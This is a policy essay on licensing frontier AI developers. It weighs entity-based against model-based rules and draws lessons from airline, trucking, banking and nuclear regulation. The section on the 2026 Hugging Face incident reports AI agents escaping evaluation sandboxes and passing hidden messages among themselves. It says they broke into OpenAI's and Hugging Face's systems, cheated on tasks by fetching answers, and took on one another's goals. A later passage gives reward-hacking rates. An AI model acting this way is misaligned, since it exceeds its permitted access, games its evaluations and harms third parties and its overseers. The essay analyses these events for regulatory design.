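In AI, the argument is about whether the law should apply to models or to the firms that make them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour regulating the firms. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They do not argue for a licence, and they leave open what duties the covered firms would have, which could range from disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear plants.

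Ball and Ramakrishnan first criticise the usual alternative, a threshold based on the computing used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. They argue that OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below this, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also improve results by giving a finished model more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations does not measure. Lawyers would also have to settle whether to count failed runs, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

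It is also hard to say when a model is new, because developers adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring fresh approval for every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule might miss an important change. Entity-based rules could instead require a firm to report any decision likely to add substantial capability, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

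Other hazards come from the firm rather than from its model's properties. A firm might let a rival government steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does next.

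The comparison fits a developer that runs its model on its own computers. It fits less well when a developer publishes the model's weights, because the weights then resemble the drug, and no later improvement in the firm's habits will make the copies safer. The best argument for model-based rules is that some of the danger is in the model itself, and the last chance to check it is before release. A model test is also fair to newcomers, because it gives the authority direct evidence about something a new firm has made when the firm has no record yet.

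A model rule can also cover firms that a spending threshold leaves out. The $1 billion threshold is meant to exempt start-ups. It would cover the year-old laboratory with several billion dollars if the laboratory planned to spend more than a billion that year, but not a firm that made a dangerous model for a tenth of that. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for the risks that remain. They would still want special rules for firms at the frontier. They also consider mixed designs, such as a law that regulates a whole firm once it has trained one very large model.

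### When a model test comes too late

Approval before release does not prevent harm during training and testing. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that was never intended for release. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities.

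The behaviour had begun in training. In May, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. One internal team noticed signs of both in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were, and the evaluations resumed. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, about seven weeks after the team first noticed the signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

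OpenAI concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to cheat on their tasks by finding the answers elsewhere. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and they took on one another's goals. None of the company's models had ever solved 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated attack by AI agents that lasted several days. About 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and their purpose was to work out how to get past the evaluation. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety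 group. They spent only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on the company's records. They stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

A rule that required approval only for released models would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack. Requiring earlier testing would not have been enough either, because the attack happened during a test. Before an authority orders a dangerous-capability test, it needs to know that the developer can contain it.

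Defenders of model-based rules can reply that the authority should demand tests throughout training, and the evidence gives them some support. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Regular checks might have revealed the trend by June. But someone at the company had already seen part of the problem in May, and the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) and incident response. A developer has to keep doing all four as it builds new models.

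The incident involved OpenAI, an established developer, so it does not show that newcomers are more dangerous. A small laboratory might have had nobody watching for such behaviour, or it might have passed the warning to its founder the same afternoon, so an assessor would have to find out which was more likely.

### Three kinds of newcomer

**A newcomer that trains its own model** has no earlier model approval to reuse, and *n* in the formula above is one. It can use standard tests and safety procedures and rent a computing centre whose physical security the authority has already checked. The authority would still have to assess the organisation before the first large training run and the model before release. Separating these judgements would save no work here, but it would let the authority make each one at the right time.

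**A newcomer that adapts an open-weight model**, whose weights anyone can download, may have thorough tests of the original to draw on. The authority should treat those results as a guide to what to test again, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards or give it new abilities, and nobody can reliably trace the effects of such a change as engineers can in a reactor. As the American rule on certified designs suggests, the authority could also ask whether the adapter understands the model well enough to answer for it without the original developer's help. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those in the July incident, so the adapter may need strong containment even though it would be far below a $1 billion threshold.

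**A newcomer that serves another firm's approved model** is most like an airline that buys an approved aircraft. If the newcomer can't alter the model and the original developer keeps the weights, the authority could accept the model's test results and ask much less of the organisation. The authority would still need to know who the customers are, who watches for misuse and who can cut off access. The hazard that both firms are most likely to leave to each other is what the newcomer connects the model to. Tests of a model that can only answer questions are weak evidence of how the same model will behave with access to customers' bank accounts, or with hundreds of copies working together. The approval should state which tools, permissions and scale the tests covered. The original developer should also have to warn the newcomer when it changes the model.

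### What a new developer could reuse

The table applies this reasoning to the main parts of an approval. It is an illustration, since no AI authority has yet run such a system.

| Part of the approval | Could a new developer reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Test results for an unchanged model | Yes, within the tools, permissions and scale that the tests assumed |
| Test results for a model it has adapted | Only to decide what to test again |
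| Standard tests and safety procedures | Yes, if its own staff can carry them out |
| Physical security of a rented computing centre | Yes, but it must control its own people's access |
| Containment and monitoring during training | No; it may buy the tools but must show that it can use them |
| Authority to stop a run, and a route for bad news to reach whoever has it | No |
| Incident reporting and emergency response | No |

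Even the reusable parts would need to be valid for much less than the ten years ONR allows. A reactor design changes little in that time, while people may find new ways to misuse an AI model within weeks of its release. An authority could let an approval lapse after a few months, or as soon as the developer makes a major change or somebody reports a serious weakness.

The parts of an approval that concern the organisation should stay with it, as a British site licence does. If a licensed laboratory sells its model to a newcomer, the test results can go with the model, but the engineers who know how it fails may not join the newcomer.

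## Can the record of founders or a parent company stand in for the firm's own?

A developer with no safety record may have founders who spent ten years at an older laboratory, or a parent company with a long history in another industry. A licensing authority could use their records to judge the developer safer or riskier than the average new firm, but only if those records help predict how safely the developer will operate.

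Individual skill carries over most easily. An engineer who has contained a misbehaving model at one laboratory will still know how to do it at the next. The best evidence of that skill is former colleagues' account of what the engineer did, since a job title shows only what the employer hoped the engineer would do.

Working procedures are harder to transfer to a new firm because they depend on several people and often on software that the old employer owns. A founder can copy the old firm's rule for halting a training run, but the rule has carried over only if staff who never worked there follow it when something goes wrong.

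An authority can check resources such as money, computing power and borrowed experts by reading the contracts, which also show when the supplier may withdraw them. Values are the hardest to check, because every applicant will claim to put safety first. The best evidence is a decision in which the founder gave up something for safety, preferably once at the old firm and again at the new one.

### The fitness test for new airlines

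American airline regulators have used personal and corporate records for decades. A new airline needs both a safety certificate from the FAA and economic authority from the Department of Transportation. The department's *U.S. Air Carriers* describes a three-part test for deciding whether an applicant is "fit, willing, and able." The department examines whether the key managers have enough business and aviation experience, and whether the team as a whole suits the planned operation. It then checks the applicant's plans and finances. Last, it assesses what it calls compliance disposition, looking for a history of safety violations or consumer fraud, or other signs that the company or its managers are unlikely to obey the rules.

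The financial requirement is the most exact. According to GAO's *Certification of New Airlines* (1996), a new airline must have enough money to cover all start-up expenses plus three months of normal operating costs.

The department also looks at "relevant corporations", which the regulations on eCFR define to include companies with significant influence over the applicant and any airline in which the applicant's directors or principal officers once had a substantial interest. So managers who ran one airline badly can't leave its record behind by starting another under a new name.

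The FAA requires a large airline to fill certain posts, including the directors of safety, operations and maintenance. A director of operations must normally have been a supervisor or manager for at least three of the previous six years, though the FAA can accept comparable experience.

A founder's bad record can keep a new firm out. Frank Lorenzo, who had led Continental and Eastern, was behind a proposed airline called ATX. Unions of pilots and machinists opposed it. In September 1993 an administrative law judge found that ATX lacked the right disposition to comply with the rules, and the US Department of Transportation later refused its application. Judging people's reputations is contentious, and a department official had wanted a hearing partly so that the decision would be "more insulated from political or other pressures", according to *ATX Inc v. United States Department of Transportation*.

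In another case, the general counsel of Boston-Maine Airways filed forged financial documents while the airline was seeking certification. *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation* recounts the department's reasoning that senior managers had either failed to supervise the application, which showed incompetence, or known the information was false and kept quiet, which showed a poor compliance disposition. Either was enough for the department to revoke the airline's authority. An AI authority could reason the same way, because a laboratory's conduct during its application is a short record of its own, and checking the application's safety claims is already safety work.

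It is less clear that good records identify safe airlines. GAO counted 180 applicants between January 1990 and July 1995. Of these, 90 began flying, 33 provisionally passed the fitness test but had not started, 47 withdrew or had their applications dismissed or denied, and ten were waiting for a decision. Department staff told GAO that most of the applicants who dropped out could not raise the money, so these figures are weak evidence of whether judging managers kept unsafe airlines out. GAO later found that new airlines had more incidents than established ones, even though the new airlines had needed a fitness finding.

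A personal record can mislead because people can work for years under a good procedure without being able to write one. The department decided that one airline applicant's key personnel had the necessary technical knowledge, but FAA inspectors then found that they could not write the required manuals. After extensive help from the FAA, they submitted procedures for replacing propellers, although the airline planned to fly only DC-9 jets. The FAA spent about 1,800 staff hours on the application before giving up.

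### ValuJet's founders

ValuJet had to pass the same test before its first flight in October 1993, seven weeks after the judge's decision on ATX. One of ValuJet's leaders, Robert Priddy, had helped start Atlantic Southeast Airlines, a regional carrier, and its president, Lewis Jordan, had been president of Continental.

The founders' experience may have helped ValuJet get started and find customers, but it did not prevent the failures in maintenance oversight that preceded the 1996 crash. By then the airline had grown so much that its managers were doing a different job from the one they had started with. The case shows that a regulator can judge a team fit and still be badly wrong about the company two years later. We can't conclude from one airline that experienced founders make no difference, because nobody knows how novices would have managed the same growth.

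The US Department of Transportation now requires airlines to report substantial changes promptly so that it can reconsider their fitness. These changes include new owners, a major change in management and a major expansion. The department's example of an expansion is a move from small aircraft to large ones, so an airline that bought many more of the same jet, as ValuJet did, might not realise that it had to report anything.

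### What new firms inherit

Research on spin-offs, firms founded by people who have left an older one, gives some idea of what carries over. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) used annual directories to trace 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. He classed 137 as spin-offs because at least one founder had worked at another local firm in the previous three years. He compared how long the firms survived, allowing for differences such as size, range of work and founders' ages.

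In their first six years, spin-offs had a failure rate about 38 per cent lower than firms whose founders had no local experience, but after that the difference was not statistically significant. Founders who had been named partners at the old firm did better than former junior lawyers, which fits the idea that they brought more clients and know-how. Their advantage was smaller when the old firm was large, perhaps because senior partners also bring habits that do not suit a small office.

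Weaknesses seem to carry over too. Spin-offs from a firm that had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail in any year as other spin-offs. If the founders' departure had simply damaged both firms, Phillips reasoned, the extra failures should have come early in the new firm's life, and they did not. Spin-offs with founders from several local firms also seemed to do worse, possibly because the founders had to reconcile different ways of working. That result was only marginally significant and rests on 19 firms, but it is still worth an authority's attention because many AI laboratories recruit their founding teams from several rivals.

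A law firm might last longer by cutting corners, so its survival doesn't show that it is safe. A second study, *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (Phillips 2005), comes closer to the question of values. It examined whether founders of Silicon Valley law firms reproduced the position of women at their old firms. Founders from firms with a long history of women in leadership were more likely to promote women to prominent positions, while founders from firms where women had long held only junior posts were less likely to do so. The effect was stronger when the new firm organised its work as the old one had, and when the founder had been a junior employee.

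Phillips suggested how a founder could copy a problem by accident, though he did not observe particular procedures moving from one firm to another. Suppose a firm offers generous parental leave but passes over the women who take it for promotion. A founder who copies the policy because it looks progressive may also reproduce that pattern. Likewise, a laboratory could copy another's rule that anyone may pause a training run, along with an unwritten custom that people who want promotion don't use it.

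Founders' early choices about how to organise a company also tend to last. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued that replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider destabilises a company, but that changing the founders' original model of employment destabilises it more. If they are right, an authority will find it easier to get a laboratory to build safety into its organisation before licensing it than to have it reorganise afterwards.

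None of this research measured accidents. The findings make it plausible that new firms inherit practices, good and bad, from their founders or parent company, but they give a licensing authority no usable estimate of how likely a laboratory's safety practices are to carry over.

### Laboratories founded by people who left others

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Both are clearly skilled, but it is harder to say how much of OpenAI's safety record belongs to them, because thousands of other people contributed to it and both left in 2024. Neither deserves blame for the Hugging Face attack in 2026 or credit for anything OpenAI has learned from it. An authority would want to know which safety decisions each of them made and what happened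 when colleagues disagreed.

Independent ratings help little here. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices, covers nine companies but neither of these laboratories. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, mainly selects companies that have released highly capable models. The index therefore tends to leave out young laboratories that have released little, although authorities know least about such applicants.

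The index collects evidence on the companies it covers, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts grade the companies, though not every expert grades every area. The overall score is the average of the area scores, with an A worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
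| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Two of these companies are spin-offs, and they are at opposite ends of the table. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic now scores slightly higher than OpenAI. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Mistral scores far below both. Two cases are too few to establish how much founders bring from their former employers, but they show that a company's origins do not determine its rating.

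### Laboratories with a strong parent or sister

xAI and DeepSeek have borrowed strength of another kind. Elon Musk founded xAI and also controls SpaceX, which has years of experience with dangerous engineering. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Such relatives can supply money, computing power and managers, but a record of launching rockets or trading shares is weak evidence that a company can contain an AI model. A powerful owner can also overrule the laboratory's safety staff, the risk that ONR found in Sizewell C's shareholders' agreement.

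xAI and DeepSeek both received an F, but the grade combines different kinds of evidence. The Future of Life Institute found a specific fault at xAI, which had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to decisions about release. The institute also reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which might mean that the company has no such team or that it has not described one. For DeepSeek, the institute found no published safety framework and thought the rating largely reflected Chinese regulation.

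The five companies that answered the institute's 35-question survey have the five highest scores. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to describe them, or perhaps describing them raises the grade. Answering is also one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit directly as well as leaving gaps in the evidence. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect less information rather than worse practice. But answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, as the almost equal scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud show.

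A laboratory's failure to answer such a survey is still some evidence that it is badly run. As a made-up example, suppose that half of all laboratories are well run, and that 80 per cent of the well-run ones would answer, compared with 40 per cent of the badly run ones. A laboratory that does not answer then has a 25 per cent chance of being well run. However, a small firm might not answer because it has no staff to spare or does not want to reveal its security arrangements. A licensing authority could avoid having to guess by making answers a condition of applying.

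The index also leaves out some of the information the authority most needs. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how much they spend on protecting model weights, and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave xAI 14 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, when the average was 40, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The score measures what a company discloses, not how good its models are.

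Tests of the models do not rely on what companies disclose. The safety company Gray Swan has published independent results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. xAI's Grok 4.7 did this 50.9 per cent of the time, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind has a much better grade than xAI in the index, but its model did worse on this test. Two other Google models did best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in content, so one company's results can vary with the model and the test.

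Better evidence about xAI may come from a voluntary accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories are supposed to set up internal controls and have an outside party assess them. Signing is only a promise, but if the authority could read xAI's assessment, it would have evidence about the laboratory itself.

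### Disagreements, departures and outsiders

Some founders leave because they object to how their employer handles safety. It would be unfair to hold the employer's later failures against them, and it makes little sense to credit them with procedures they thought inadequate. Others may leave because safety reviews slowed them down, and few will tell a regulator so. The reasons founders give after leaving are therefore weak evidence. Messages written during the dispute are better, especially if they show what the founder proposed and what the employer would have had to give up.

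Former colleagues could confirm a founder's account if they were free to talk. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise the company. An authority that relied on references would need a law allowing people to answer its questions despite such agreements. It should also ask for witnesses the founder did not choose.

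Key people may leave the new firm too. Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders and its first chief executive, left about a year after it started. If an authority had licensed the laboratory partly because of him, it would have had to reconsider. An authority may also need to reassess the firm that the founders left. Phillips found that a law firm's failure rate rose more than fourfold just after one of its lawyers left to start a new firm, and then declined slowly. If an AI laboratory's safety depends on its people, it may likewise become less safe when a team takes its good practices to a new company.

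Even if the same people remain in charge, they can change their minds or come under new pressure. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A founder's past commitment is therefore a poor substitute for a duty written into a licence.

One objection to relying on pedigree is that it hurts competition by favouring people who have already worked at a few large companies, most of them in one country. A capable team from a university or another industry would start at a disadvantage whatever its practices. This would be hard to defend if pedigree were weak evidence, and a rough calculation suggests that it is weaker evidence than a practical test.

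Suppose half of all new laboratories are safe, and that a founder's old employer has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose also that the new laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of inheriting the old one's safety practices, good or bad, and otherwise resembles the average newcomer. The probability that it is safe is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

Suppose the authority stages an emergency that 90 per cent of safe laboratories handle well and 30 per cent of unsafe ones do. A laboratory of outsiders that passes has a 75 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 62 per cent for an untested laboratory with famous founders. If the laboratory with famous founders also passes, its chance of being safe rises to 83 per cent. Under these assumptions, pedigree is some evidence of safety, but the authority should not accept it instead of the test or reject a laboratory for lacking it.

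### Turning a borrowed record into evidence

A laboratory that wants credit for its founders' experience should say exactly which experience it is relying on. "Our head of security came from a leading laboratory" is too vague to check. A better claim would be that she ran the response to a particular theft attempt at her old laboratory and has set up the same response at the new one. The authority can then ask her old employer for the incident report and check her account against it.

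Next, the authority should test whether the practice works without her. It could rehearse a similar theft one night when she is away, using staff who had never worked with her before. If they can't stop the files from being copied or don't know whom to call, the laboratory has hired a skilled person but does not yet have her old employer's procedure. The laboratory can train its staff and try again, and the second attempt will show how quickly it corrects a weakness.

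If a laboratory relies on its parent company for security staff and computing access, the authority should check that their agreement would preserve both during a dispute. The agreement should also state who can overrule a decision to stop a training run. If the parent can, the authority has to assess the parent as well.

If the case for a licence rests on particular people, the authority could approve them by name for specific posts, such as the one with the power to halt a run. The approval would end when they left, and the laboratory would have to name a qualified deputy in advance so that a resignation didn't leave the post empty. The authority should judge candidates on comparable experience, as the FAA can, so that someone who has run emergency response at a chemical plant could qualify after learning how AI systems fail.

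The authority should also set a date after which the record of the founders or parent company no longer counts. In the law firms Phillips studied, the advantage was detectable for six years, but a laboratory that doubles its staff every six months will be a very different organisation long before that. One year, or the first large training run if it comes sooner, might be long enough. After that, the laboratory will have incidents, arguments and corrections of its own, and its founders' old employers will know very little about them.

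## How have probationary and restricted licences worked in other industries?

A new firm has to operate for a while before it has a safety record, and regulators in several industries let it do so on limited terms. Some grant a probationary licence, which ends unless the holder passes a review. Others impose a scope limit, which restricts what the firm may do, how much of it, or where.

### Probation for American trucking firms

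The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) puts each new interstate trucking firm on probation for 18 months. Under the current rule, eCFR's *New entrant safety monitoring procedures*, the agency monitors the firm's trucks at the roadside and audits the firm once it has enough records. Accumulating those records generally takes at least three months, according to the text reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance company.

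The auditor checks whether the firm has basic controls for managing safety. FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008) raised the pass standard and named 16 regulations as essential to those controls. The firm gets its result within 45 days. According to FMCSA, a firm that passes and has no later problems receives permanent authority when the 18 months end. eCFR's *Conclusion of 18-month safety monitoring period* adds that the firm must not be under an outstanding agency order to stop operating or correct its controls. A firm that refuses the audit loses its registration and must stop interstate work on the 11th day after the notice.

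FMCSA's programme for new trucking firms does not limit how many trucks a firm may run, so an unsafe new firm can do as much harm in its first month as an established firm of the same size. The audit is also mostly about paperwork. FleetOwner's *New carrier your FMCSA safety audit may now be conducted remotely* reports that since late 2018 FMCSA has been able to audit firms remotely in all 50 states by asking them to upload records. Auditors can check more firms this way, but they see only the records each firm sends.

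Firms that completed probation still crashed more often than established firms with similar fleets, so passing does not show that a firm is as safe as an established one. The programme might still have prevented some crashes, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

### Firms that return under another name

Trucking firms can also escape probation. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* describes how a firm that expects to fail it can let its registration number lapse and apply for another. The firm then gets a clean record and a new 18-month probation while keeping the same trucks, drivers and managers. FreightWaves identified 32 firms that had declared 38 vehicles between them, although roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082. Inspectors had stopped one Ford pickup under seven different firms' numbers.

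FMCSA forbids firms to re-register to avoid penalties or orders. The industry calls firms that do this "chameleon carriers". Since 2012, FMCSA's rules have also allowed it to combine the records of related firms. But enforcement has been "essentially nonexistent", according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Chameleon Carriers*.

FMCSA may also have too many firms to audit. FreightWaves puts new registrations at well over 150,000 a year and argues that the agency can't audit a meaningful share of them in time. At that rate, about 225,000 firms would be on probation at once if none dropped out. Suppose the agency audits half of the firms on probation, an audit removes 80 per cent of the unsafe firms it examines, and half of the removed firms return under another name. Probation would then permanently remove only 20 per cent of unsafe firms.

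Some people buy an older trucking firm's registration because freight brokers trust older firms. A new registration costs about $300 in fees, but buyers pay $5,000, $10,000 or more for an old one, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA* (2026). In March 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration warned that it would cancel every registration involved in such a sale. If firms can buy a record, its length is weak evidence about the people now using it.

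The government has begun to check who is behind each trucking registration. Under the old system, an applicant needed only a name, an email address and a physical address. Motus, which replaced it in May 2026, requires government identification and facial scans, according to Blaze Media's *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026). Garner-Bunch's *Catching chameleons* (2026) reports that Congress also has two bills on repeat offenders, the SAFE and REVOKE acts. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately inactivate certain registrations, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026). Identity checks should make it harder for an owner to start again with a clean record, though the owner could still ask a relative to apply.

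### British banks with £50,000 of deposits

Banking regulators limit new firms much more tightly. A bank failure causes financial harm, so I compare only how the licences are designed.

In Britain a new bank can choose to start under restrictions, in a stage called mobilisation. It may accept no more than £50,000 of deposits in total and should complete the stage within 12 months, according to guidance that the Bank of England updated in March 2026. It must apply to leave at least three months before the deadline, so it has at most nine months to prepare.

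Mobilisation helps new banks that need investors, recruits and suppliers to finish their preparations, because these groups might not commit to a bank without a licence. Griffin's *What does authorised with restrictions mean* explains that Griffin used mobilisation to test its products and connect to outside systems it could not use before authorisation. The bank left mobilisation in February 2024.

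To enter this stage, a bank must have a full business plan, enough capital for the stage, and a chair, a chief executive and one other executive. Its computer systems may exist only in outline, and its policies may still be unwritten. To leave, it must finish both, fill all its key senior posts, and give the regulators evidence that it has completed each task, such as documents approved by its board.

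During mobilisation the regulators meet regularly with the bank and read its monthly board papers, so they can see whether its managers deliver what they promised. The Bank of England regards this as important evidence of readiness. Managers often underestimate the time they need, especially to build and test computer systems. A bank that runs out of time or falls short of the standard may lose its authorisation or give it up, but it would have only £50,000 of deposits to repay.

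The same low limit means regulators learn little about how the bank would handle many customers or a large loan book. They also depend on the bank's honesty. An enforcement notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes a firm that left mobilisation without the required capital, failed to report the shortfall and repeatedly misled the PRA.

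Supervision continues after the restrictions end. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) classes banks that have been fully authorised for one to five years as "growing", and says many of them are expanding fast, losing money and relying on regular injections of capital. The Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)* tells new banks that their controls must develop in step with their growth. In *Non-systemic UK banks* (2021), the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects new and growing banks to plan for a solvent exit, in which a bank closes while it can still repay everyone.

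### Australia's restricted licence

Australia introduced a similar licence in 2018. A new bank could do a limited range of business for two years and then had to qualify for a full licence or leave the industry, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA establishes new restricted ADI licensing framework*. APRA is the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, and an ADI is an authorised deposit-taking institution, such as a bank.

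APRA began to review the scheme in 2020 and concluded that its approach needed to focus more on whether a new bank could last and less on the short-term aim of getting a licence (APRA, 2021). In February 2021, while working on the changes, APRA confirmed that it had revoked the licence of Xinja, one of the new banks.

APRA adopted tighter rules that August. A restricted bank must now do a small-scale launch of both a deposit product and one that earns income, such as a loan, before it can get a full licence. It also needs more advanced plans for leaving the market, including how it might return deposits, according to Finextra's *Australia to impose tighter restrictions on new challenger banks*.

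Requiring a bank to offer both deposits and loans makes the trial a better test. Banks usually pay interest on deposits, so attracting deposits does not show that a bank can make money. Making some loans shows whether it can find and judge borrowers, although two years may be too short to learn whether they will repay.

APRA has not always enforced the two-year limit. It gave IN1Bank, then the only bank with a restricted licence, extra time because of Covid-19 and a change in APRA's approach, according to FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank’s licence as restricted ADI*. Both reasons were outside the bank's control. APRA said it did not see the decision as a precedent, but other applicants now know that it can extend the deadline.

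### Closer supervision of new American banks

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks. It examined new banks more often and set stricter capital requirements for them during their first three years. In 2009 it extended this period to seven years for the state-chartered banks it supervised, according to *De Novo Bank Formation*, a guide by the law firm Vedder Price. During the financial crisis, new banks failed more than twice as often as small established ones.

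More than 1,500 banks opened in the United States between 1995 and 2007, and more than 200 of roughly that generation (about 13 per cent) failed, according to Banking Exchange's *Voila bank de novo*. Many of the failures came during the property crash, so the figure partly reflects how badly young banks cope with a recession. The Minneapolis Fed's *De novo banks* attributes their weakness to low earnings, risky lending and unstable funding in the years before they build up steady deposits.

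A new company's problems may not appear during a short probation. Yom's *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis* describes new banks as sound in their early years, with plenty of capital and few bad loans, but more likely to fail than established banks. A bad loan can look healthy until the borrower stops paying. Similarly, GAO found that new airlines had the most incidents in their third year.

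It is hard to tell whether seven years of close supervision made new banks safer, because hardly any opened. Banking Exchange counted only five after October 2009. American Banker's *Pre-crisis de novo banks were crowded out* reports that the FDIC later announced a return to a three-year period to encourage new banks. The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, blamed the poor economy for the shortage, while Vedder Price also blamed heavier regulation. A strict licence can reduce failures just by keeping firms out, so a regulator should count rejected and discouraged applicants as well as failures.

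### Fleet caps for new airlines

When the US Department of Transportation grants a new airline economic authority, it can limit how long the authority lasts, what service the airline offers, and the number, type or size of its aircraft. An airline that wants to exceed a limit must first show that it is fit for the larger operation. A new airline must also report on its operations, finances and managers within 45 days of the end of its first year of flying.

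Shuttle America, a regional airline in Connecticut, planned to start with two 50-seat aircraft and expand to nine within a year. The Department of Transportation's certificate limited it to nine aircraft until another fitness review, according to Aviation Week's *DOT*. The limit matched the plan the department had examined, so it did not delay the airline's expansion to nine.

The fleet limit for ValuJet's 1996 restart rose within days, but a cap of nine aircraft when it first started flying would have required the airline to return to the Department of Transportation after about five months.

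The cap only triggers a review, and the result depends on what the department examines. The department might approve a tenth aircraft because the airline has enough money and good managers, even if its mechanics are already falling behind. It would need the FAA's inspection findings to see the maintenance problem.

The U.S. Department of Transportation can also limit how often an airline flies. An air taxi, for example, must fly fewer than five times a week on each route. SkyWest Charter wanted to exceed this limit with 30-seat jets, so it applied for wider authority. The department tentatively found it fit, subject to conditions (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025). Anyone with a timetable can check whether an airline is keeping to a weekly limit, which saves inspectors work.

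### Hold points at Darlington

In April 2025 Canada licensed Ontario Power Generation (OPG) to build a small reactor at Darlington, where OPG already runs a nuclear power station. The case therefore shows how hold points work for an experienced operator but offers little evidence about first-time licensees.

The construction licence lasts until March 2035 but does not allow Ontario Power Generation (OPG) to operate the reactor, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc. to construct* (2025). OPG needs consent at three hold points: before laying the reactor building's foundation, before installing the reactor pressure vessel, and before testing the finished systems without fuel.

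The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision* (2025) explains how OPG can pass each one. The commission's staff listed the commitments OPG had to meet and the documents it had to submit for each. The criteria are supposed to be "clear and objective". Staff must accept all of these before they can recommend consent, and the commission gave one senior official the power to decide whether to grant it.

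On 25 March 2026, OPG asked to pass the first hold point. Staff completed their assessment two days later, and the official, Ramzi Jammal, gave his consent on 30 March (Jammal, 2026, *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 1*). The decision took five days, probably because staff had already checked most of the documents. An agreed list allows a quick decision, but it may omit a problem that nobody foresaw.

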